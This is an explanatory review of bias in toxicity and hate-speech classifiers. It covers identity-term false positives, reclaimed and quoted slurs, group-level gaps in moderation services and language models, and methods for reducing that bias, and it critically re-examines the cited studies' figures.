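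Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness. The test sentences are short, in English, and presented without any surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

### Commercial services in 2024

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The table shows two of them: Civil Comments, the archive of news comments, and ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of statements about groups in which the hate is mostly implicit.

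| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
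| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The figure of 33% for the share of toxic ToxiGen texts that OpenAI missed looks wrong, because its published accuracy of 70% would imply that it missed about 54%. The Civil Comments results probably overstate how well the services perform, because this part of the audit used only comments on which all annotators agreed.

Averages over a dataset can hide extreme results for one group. ToxiGen contained 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Most services also missed hate against disabled people especially often, and Microsoft's did poorly at detecting hate against Asian and Latino people as well.

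The audit included a swap test that avoids the problem of comparing different texts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues replaced terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority, using about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised scores in every service. "Gay" raised the average score the most, by 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. The gaps were narrower in hateful sentences, probably because those sentences already scored close to the maximum.

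Two members of the team then read a sample of 928 false positives, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral statements that were flagged mainly because of the identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's errors, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Perspective's share is low partly because it flagged few statements of any kind. On ToxiGen, it flagged about 13% of statements, although half were toxic. The readers also thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, so some of the measured error comes from wrong labels in the datasets.

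*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. The systems included Perspective, newer moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, and language models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Positive sentences without slurs averaged below 0.02 in most systems, but about 0.1 in Perspective and Mistral's endpoint. Praise of white nationalists scored above 0.99 in Mistral's endpoint, though many people would not consider that an error.

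The systems disagreed much more about hateful sentences. The same sentences about Christians scored an average of 0.97 in Mistral's endpoint and 0.59 in Perspective. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2. The language models also applied different cut-offs to different groups, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet might label a sentence about one group hateful but not a sentence with the same score about another. A researcher's conclusion about which group receives more hate could therefore depend on which system they use and whether they record labels or scores.

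### Language models in 2026

Wang and Song ran four language models on HateCheck in September 2026. To isolate the effect of the identity term, they used the 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group they calculated an excess error:

Excess error = average over templates of (error on this group's version − mean error on the other six versions)

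An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. On hateful templates, a positive result means the model misses hate against this group more often than the same hate against other groups.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates where the verdict changed with the group | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
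| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless sentences cleared, did not reveal the problem. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women (about 10%), compared with an average of roughly 1.5% for the other groups. It also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than hate against others.

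The models had to give a short reason for each verdict. When Hy4 missed a statement about women, it often described it as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet called the same statement about another group an attack on a protected group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. For example, Hy4 cleared "I really can't stand women like you" and flagged the version about trans people.

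Wang and Song tried to reduce the bias by giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The reason given in its output was that immigrants weren't on the list.

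GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but this gap partly reflects HateCheck's inclusion of reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Those slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people. On the templates shared by all groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Wang and Song attribute this remainder to reclaimed slurs as well, which can't be right, since the shared templates contain none. The remainder comes from at most five sentences, and with four models and seven groups to compare, a gap whose interval starts this close to zero could easily be chance. Reclaimed slurs need separate tests, such as the audit of four moderation models in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

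The HateCheck sentences have been public since 2020, so they may have been in the models' training data. That would tend to hide errors, so the low false positive rates are less reassuring and the gap for women is harder to dismiss. All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested only one basic prompt and one definition, so the results may not hold in other settings. The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their verdicts, because a model's explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its answer and because Wang and Song sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases.

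Part of the gap for women may come from the swap itself. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore easier to read as a threat against an individual, which is the reason DeepSeek's output gave for clearing it. Adding men as an eighth group would help test this explanation. The explanation can't account for every miss, since Hy4 also cleared "Women are just so sickening", which plainly refers to women in general.

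The differences between models are much larger than these differences between groups. *Safety-Flag* tested language models on the same balanced set of items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The newer GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Switching models mid-study could therefore change the measured amount of abuse far more than an 8-point gap for one group would. But a study that uses one model throughout can still get the comparison between groups wrong, and *Safety-Flag*'s overall error rates don't show how large that error would be.

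## Why are reclaimed and quoted slurs flagged as abuse?

Toxicity classifiers learn to give slurs a lot of weight because a slur is usually stronger evidence of abuse than an ordinary identity term. As a result, they flag many posts that don't attack anyone. Better language models can fix these errors when a post quotes a slur, since the surrounding words usually show that it is a quotation. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the words alone may not show whether a slur used among friends is friendly or hostile, and no model can recover facts about the speaker that the text doesn't contain.

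### How the same words can attack or bond

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use to express pride or solidarity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Robin Jeshion in separating two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, of which the n-word is the standard example, members use the word with each other as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

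Quotation depends on a different distinction, between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "bananas". Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word, while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Similarly, a woman who reports that a stranger shouted a slur at her mentions the slur, as does a teacher who explains why nobody should say it.

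Suppose that a short comment consists of a greeting and the f-word:

| Situation | What the slur does | Does the text show this? |
|---|---|---|
| A gay man posts the comment under a close friend's holiday photo | Bonds | No |
| A stranger posts the comment under the same photo | Attacks | No |
| The friend copies the stranger's comment into a complaint to the site | Reports | Yes, if the reader sees the whole complaint |
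| Another user copies the comment and adds that it is disgusting | Condemns | Yes, if the reader sees the whole reply |

The friend and the stranger wrote identical text, so a classifier that sees only the text has to give both comments the same score. If 70% of such greetings on a site pass between friends, its best estimate of the probability of abuse is 30%. Any threshold will then either flag all the friendly greetings or miss all the hostile ones.

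The missing facts include who wrote the comment, who it was meant for and what they had said to each other before. People can't reliably guess these facts either. In *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), 33 volunteers labelled sentences containing queer slang. Their chance-corrected agreement with the project's main annotator was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group concerned.

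Chance and colleagues gave annotators the text of each post without the author's profile picture, followers or replies. Two annotators put opposite labels on a short post containing the b-word because one read it as an allusion to Beyoncé and the other saw no meaning in it. Another post adapted song lyrics. Some posts contained no slur, since the f-word can mean a cigarette in British English and the b-word can mean a dog.

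Even the author's identity may not settle whether a slur is reclaimed. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed did not reclaim the f-word, feeling that it belonged more to cisgender gay men. Another interviewee distinguished the n-word ending in -a, which Black speakers more often reclaim, from the form ending in -er, which signals malice more strongly.

### QueerReclaimLex and the models of 2023

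Perspective has rated tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter et al., 2024) tests whether reclaimed slurs cause such errors. To build a dataset called QueerReclaimLex, the researchers started with three million tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic but that seemed to use a slur without contempt. They turned 109 of these into templates by removing the slur, then filled each gap with each of eight words in turn, including "queer" and the f-word.

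Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether the sentences were harmful, with two annotators for each sentence. They answered once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur names (in-group) and once assuming the author did not (out-group). They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% from an out-group author. Most sentences judged harmful from an in-group author applied the slur to somebody else. Sentences that recalled being called a slur were never judged harmful from an in-group author. Sentences that quoted or discussed a slur were less likely than other uses to be judged harmful from an out-group author.

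The definition of harm accounts for some of the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%. Nine of the eleven criteria that Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators apply only to out-group authors, including the one about using a slur pejoratively. They also dropped 88 sentences on which the two annotators gave opposite answers, so the remaining labels are more consistent than the community's judgments.

Dorn and colleagues then asked three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, how harmful each sentence was. With a plain prompt, the best F1 was 0.36 against the in-group judgments and 0.72 against the out-group judgments. They concluded that the models treated everyone as an outsider. That is plausible, but F1 is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how common harmful sentences are. A program that flagged every sentence would score about 0.27 on the in-group judgments and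 0.90 on the out-group ones, beating the best model on out-group speech.

The same problem affects the most striking claim in the paper, that the models did worst when the text itself showed that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "us". F1 on those 464 sentences never rose above 0.24. But the published rates imply that only 15 of the 464 were harmful, and F1 will be low in such a set even if a model makes fairly few mistakes. False positive rates, worked out from the published figures, give a different picture:

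| Model, plain prompt | Harmless in-group sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged when the text reveals an in-group author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 80% | about 60% |
| LLaMA 2 | about 70% | about 45% |
| Mistral 7B | about 40% | about 30% |

The models therefore did respond to signs that the author belonged to the group, though nowhere near enough.

Missing information about the writer explained only part of the errors. When Dorn and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that an in-group member had written the post, the best in-group F1 rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising F1 to 0.53 for LLaMA 2 and 0.47 for GPT-3.5. The models also relied heavily on which slur a post contained. The choice among the eight slurs explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation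 in each model's scores under the plain prompt.

These error rates are out of date, since all three models were old by 2026. It is worth testing whether newer models still fail to make good use of information about who is speaking.

### How far members of a group agree

Developers often try to improve labels by hiring annotators from the group that a post concerns. Chance and colleagues tested whether such annotators agree with each other about slurs. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate speech datasets, and selected 100 texts for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Six or nine people annotated each text, drawn from a pool of 21 from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. The annotators answered seven questions, including whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report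 the post if its author were a member of the group or an outsider.

The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns compare the annotators with Perspective's score for "identity attack", a category close to hate speech. The gap is the absolute difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post, averaged over all posts.

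| Slur | Agreement, average of seven questions | Agreement on whether the slur is reclaimed | Gap with Perspective, in-group author | Gap with Perspective, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

When annotators labelled posts as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, they were unanimous on only 3–7% of posts, and almost all of those unanimous labels were "neither". They agreed somewhat more on whether a slur was derogatory, with an alpha of 0.19 to 0.33.

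Chance and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in experience and argue against treating it as noise. Their seven interviews support this to some extent. Interviewees described different boundaries around the same word, shaped by where they grew up and whom they had heard using it. But the annotators also had no training and little context, and some said they couldn't tell the two forms of reclamation apart. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm and got a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors. The questions and words differed, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but some of the disagreement over the 300 posts probably comes from the instructions.

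Alpha can also understate agreement. It was −0.06 on whether to report n-word posts by out-group authors, which could happen even if nearly everyone said yes to nearly every post. When answers vary so little, a few dissenting answers are enough to bring alpha down to zero.

Averaged over all three slurs, the gap with Perspective was 0.30 for an in-group author and 0.22 for an out-group author. Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective's scores fit the assumption that an outsider is speaking. But the table shows that this difference comes from the n-word. The two gaps are almost equal for the f-word, and for the b-word the scores fit an in-group author slightly better.

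Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, so the pattern can be explained without supposing that the classifier makes hidden assumptions about authors. A classifier that simply scored the n-word high would agree with people's judgments of outsiders who use it and disagree with their judgments of Black speakers. The choice of posts may also have affected the size of the gaps. Chance and colleagues picked texts that Detoxify rated as clearly toxic or clearly not toxic. Because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, the sample may include few posts that Perspective would score near the middle.

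### Eight newer systems

Perspective's replacements don't do well on these posts either. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang ran the same 300 posts through four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Llama model trained on chat logs) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They counted a post as reclaimed if most annotators thought it was, and as derogatory otherwise. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The moderation systems did no better as a group than the general models.

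About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were more accurate than that, and only with a longer prompt that explained reclamation. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so in this test it flagged slurs almost regardless of how they were used.

Chance and Chang had to convert several kinds of classifier output into "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and the conversion is sometimes doubtful. WildGuard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, but they counted its "harmful request" flag as "derogatory". They did the same with Llama Guard's "unsafe" flag, although a post can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur. They also report written labels and reasons from OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which normally returns only category scores, so it is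 unclear which model wrote them.

A more basic mismatch is that the annotators and the language models were answering different questions. The annotators had to assume that the author was in-group when they decided whether a slur was reclaimed, but the basic prompt for the models did not mention the author. This difference must explain some of the low agreement.

The systems did worst on the n-word, for which almost every kappa was negative. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that moderation systems serve Black users worst. But the annotators themselves agreed no better than chance on which uses of the n-word were reclaimed. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, shows how much this matters:

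R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Here α is the agreement between individual annotators, k is the number of annotators, and R is the reliability of their average answer. No system is likely to correlate with that average much better than √R. This ceiling is about 0.84 for the b-word (nine annotators), 0.62 for the f-word (six) and zero for the n-word (six). A majority vote discards some information, so the real ceilings are probably a little lower.

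The systems could therefore have done much better on the b-word and the f-word, and their poor results there are real failures. We can learn almost nothing about the systems from the n-word result, since even a perfect judge of the community's views would have scored near zero. Perspective's gap of 0.42 is better evidence of unfairness to Black users. It reflects the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't depend on annotators agreeing about which posts are reclaimed.

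All the general models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might do considerably better on the b-word and the f-word. The same upper limit on performance would still apply to the n-word.

### What a definition in the prompt changes

Chance and Chang also tested whether explaining reclamation to the systems would change their answers. The longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume an in-group author. F1 for detecting reclaimed posts rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's system. It fell for Llama 3.1 and the chat-log model, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right. Chance and Chang could not vary the instructions for Llama Guard and WildGuard, so each has only one result.

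The experiment can't show that definitions caused the gains in the general models, because the longer prompt also gave the models the annotators' assumption about the author. That assumption alone could have made them answer "reclaimed" more often. With the longer prompt, the models' written reasons repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", even when explaining why a slur was derogatory, and lost much of the vocabulary specific to each slur.

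ShieldGemma gives a cleaner test, since the only addition to its written policy was a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Most of the gain therefore came from flagging both kinds of post less, which raises F1 when most posts are reclaimed, and labeling every post "reclaimed" would have given an F1 of 0.74.

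### Giving the classifier the author's profile

A platform could account for the author's identity by giving its classifier the author's profile. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition with 19 teams, tested this idea on tweets containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people. The teams had to decide whether each term was reclaimed, using either the tweet alone or the tweet and the author's short biography.

In some collections, the tweet alone can be enough to identify reclaimed slurs. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a small system that uses only the tweet. It found 76% of reclaimed uses in Italian and 88% in Spanish, but only 32% in English. F1 for reclaimed uses was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. The Spanish score is lower than the Italian one because nearly two-thirds of the Spanish tweets that the system labelled reclaimed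 were not.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to make better use of the biographies. They used a language model to guess from each tweet and biography whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained one network on these guesses and combined it with a second network trained to detect reclaimed slurs. The combination did no better than a single network given the tweet and biography together. Average F1 over the two classes was 0.88 for the combination and 0.90 for the single network in Italian, and 0.64 and 0.67 in Spanish. Neither difference was statistically significant.

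An explicit guess about identity added nothing measurable, but biographies may still be useful, because the simpler network read them too. One reason for the result may be that belonging to the community is different from reclaiming a slur. The language model marked about 40% of the authors as affiliated with the community, while only 15–19% of the tweets contained a reclaimed term. Members also describe themselves neutrally, argue with each other and sometimes insult each other.

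Inferring sexual orientation to excuse a slur poses a serious privacy risk because it creates a record that could be used for other purposes. A wrong guess could also lead the system to flag a gay man whose profile says nothing about him. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the danger of stereotyping, and they published no results about individual users. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities altogether because it "supports surveillance infrastructure". That objection is hard to answer because the extra guess improved accuracy so little.

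### Slang that isn't a slur

Classifiers also flag in-group language that contains no slur. Veloso and colleagues collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. The examples cover more than 500 terms, and only about 15% of the terms in the original lists were marked as potentially offensive. A small classifier used to filter training text for language models flagged 7.8% of the examples as toxic. HateBERT, a BERT model trained to detect implicit hate, flagged 31.2%.

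Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but expressions such as "throw shade" and "drag family" could score just as high. Many such expressions come from drag culture and have roots in Black and Latino communities. Veloso and colleagues did not run the classifiers on comparable slang from other groups, so the overall rates don't show how much of the problem is specific to queer language. HateBERT may flag a lot of informal speech in general. The differences between terms are more informative. They suggest that a list of reclaimed slurs would not protect everyone whose speech these classifiers misread.

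### Quoting hate in order to oppose it

People who argue against hateful statements often repeat words from them. Gligorić and colleagues paired hateful statements with counterspeech, in this case a reply to each statement written by a human expert. The replies typically repeated a few words of the original. An ideal classifier would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
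|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity-attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the mentions as uses. In a combined test on hate speech and misinformation, it falsely flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had misclassified, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This is consistent with the idea that confusing mention with use causes the false flags, but replies that are hard to read for some other reason would produce the same pattern.

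The rate also varied with the group being defended. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people, 5% of those defending Muslims and 1% of those defending women. Identity terms may explain the difference, but so may the claims the replies had to repeat, because antisemitic conspiracy theories are easier to recognise than most sexist remarks.

In the hate speech test, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies that contained quotation marks and 7% of the rest, perhaps because people quote the worst language word for word. But the test seems to have included only 90 replies, and the percentages imply that only seven had quotation marks, two of which GPT-4 flagged. The difference was also present for misinformation, at 25% against 10%, and was statistically significant there, which makes the pattern more believable.

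Explaining the distinction worked much better here than explaining reclamation did, probably because a reply usually contains evidence that its author disagrees with the words it repeats. Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. It then flagged 1.6% of the replies instead of 8.9%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

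Small open models continued to make this mistake. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models, including Llama 3, on HateCheck and found that they performed worst on sentences opposing hate, such as one calling people bigots for saying that they hate gay people. Telling the models that some statements are offensive without being hateful improved their results. The four newer models that Wang and Song tested wrongly flagged at most about 9% of HateCheck's harmless sentences overall, so they probably make far fewer errors about quotation.

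A more controlled test uses pairs of sentences that contain the same slur. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 72 such pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin script. One sentence in each pair is supposed to use the slur against a woman, and the other condemns or discusses it. Counting slurs labels exactly half the sentences correctly, because it gives both sentences in a pair the same label. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so it can't do well by flagging everything or nothing.

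Yadav and Bhardwaj trained five simple classifiers with the slur itself hidden, then tested them on sentence patterns not seen in training. The best classifier labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of the pairs. It labelled all 72 harmless sentences correctly, so its errors were all missed abuse. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly, including these. But the same model had helped to write the test, and all the sentences come from 40 tidy patterns, so its perfect score is a best case for real posts.

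Some of the labels are also questionable. The paper's main example of slur use is a sentence saying that a girl was called a slur, which most readers would take as a report. The language model marked two patterns as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. So some of the "missed abuse" may be correct readings of sentences that only describe what happened.

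## Can the bias be removed from the classifier?

Developers have removed much of the bias attached to particular identity terms, but mostly for terms they listed in advance. Before 2025, they usually did this by changing how they trained small classifiers. Recent work more often leaves the model unchanged and adds information to its input, such as a written policy or facts about the text's author.

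### Adding or reweighting examples

Dixon and colleagues made false positive rates more equal by adding only 4,620 harmless texts containing the over-represented terms, but they had to match these to the existing data by term and length. The added texts came from an encyclopaedia, which is an odd source for a classifier that has to judge personal remarks, since few articles contain a sentence like "I am a gay man".

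Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, got a similar effect without new text. They gave each training comment a weight that determines how much it counts:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here y is the comment's label (toxic or harmless) and z is the identity term it contains. P(y | z) is the share of comments containing z that have label y. Q(y) is the share of comments that would have label y in unbiased data. Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the label's share in the whole dataset.

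In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. A toxic comment containing the word gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. After weighting, the 498 toxic comments count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the toxic share is 9.6% and the word alone no longer predicts toxicity.

| Training data | Repair | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive equality difference |
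|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.41 |
| Wikipedia | Added examples | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.29 |
| Wikipedia | Weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.80 |
| Civil Comments | None | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.09 |
| Civil Comments | Added examples | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.18 |
| Civil Comments | Weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

The templates cover about 50 terms, so 7.41 corresponds to an average gap of 15 percentage points per term, and 4.80 to a gap of 10. Both repairs left most of the bias in the Wikipedia classifier but almost eliminated it in the Civil Comments classifier. The two experiments used different networks as well as different data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

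Weighting reduces accuracy only slightly, but it assumes that naming a group is unrelated to whether a comment is abusive. On a site where people attack gay users more than others, a classifier trained this way will tend to underestimate the abuse in comments that mention them. Weighting also gives a network no new examples of how people use a rare term such as "bisexual".

### Penalising reliance on the term

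Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, and the sum runs over the identity terms in a comment. φ(w) measures how much the hate score changes, on average, when the term w is hidden and a language model varies the words around it. α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ is an average over many possible sets of surrounding words, the penalty discourages "Muslim" from affecting the score by itself, but still allows it to affect the score in combination with a threat.

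Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab with a list of 25 identity terms. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the terms and that they assumed were harmless. For comparison, they also tried deleting the terms. The rates below for harmless Gab posts are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged | News articles flagged |
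|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Terms deleted | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 31% | 9% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 31% | 12% | 10% |

Deleting the identity terms halved the false alarms on news, but the classifier missed more hate. The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news just as much without missing more hate, although it flagged more harmless posts on Gab itself. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

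Zhao and colleagues object that methods like this discard useful evidence, since an identity term can be essential to recognising an attack. They instead gave BERT a score for how subjective each comment was, along with whether it contained identity terms. They expected attacks to express opinions more often than harmless comments do. F1 rose by up to 2.4 points over ordinary BERT and 1.9 points over Kennedy and colleagues' method. But there are obvious exceptions, since "I love being gay" is harmless and highly subjective, and a hateful essay can be written as a list of facts.

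### Hiding the identity during training

Adversarial correction is meant to stop the classifier's internal representation of a comment from encoding which group the comment mentions. A second classifier learns to predict the group from that representation. Training then adjusts the representation so that the group is harder to predict but toxicity can still be detected.

In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) tested an adversarial correction for the bias on Civil Comments. F1 for toxicity was 0.64 without the correction and 0.63–0.64 with it. They also trained classifiers on comments that didn't mention religion and tested them on comments that did. The best corrected version scored 0.59 and the uncorrected one 0.57, a tiny gain based on a single run of each version.

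The correction also may not have erased much information about the specific group. The second classifier's F1 for identifying that group was only 0.07 before the correction, so there was little to remove. It was 0.08 in the version whose predictions Schäfer and colleagues examined most closely. That version also learned to detect whether a comment mentioned any group, which may have restored some of the information.

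### Annotators from the affected groups

None of these methods can fix a wrong label. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested specialised rater pools, groups of annotators recruited by the identity they report. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, giving 382,500 annotations.

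The average rating of each specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. The differences ran in both directions. In a regression, control raters were slightly less likely than LGBTQ raters to call a comment toxic, yet they called more of the strongly disputed comments toxic. Changing the annotators would therefore change many individual labels without clearly raising or lowering the average. Specialised pools probably would not reduce false positives across the board.

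The recruitment may have hidden some disagreement because a vendor picked the people who scored highest on a screening test, though Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous questions about the two groups out of it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that a BERT model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was sometimes competitive with Perspective, despite having far less training data. But each further group needs its own pool of raters, who have to disclose their identity to a vendor and read abuse about their own group. Chance and colleagues found low agreement among community members, so five raters may not represent a community's view.

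### Lower scores or better discrimination?

A repair can reduce false positives simply by lowering every score. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.7:

| Classifier | Harmless comments | Abusive comments | Harmless flagged | Abusive flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.88 |
| All scores 0.1 lower | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.88 |
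| Better discrimination | 0.30, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.94 |

Lowering the scores has the same effect as raising the threshold. It removes the false positive but makes the classifier miss another abusive comment, and AUC doesn't change because the ranking is the same. To detect real improvement, a developer can compare AUC among comments that mention the group, or compare true positive rates at thresholds that give the same false positive rate.

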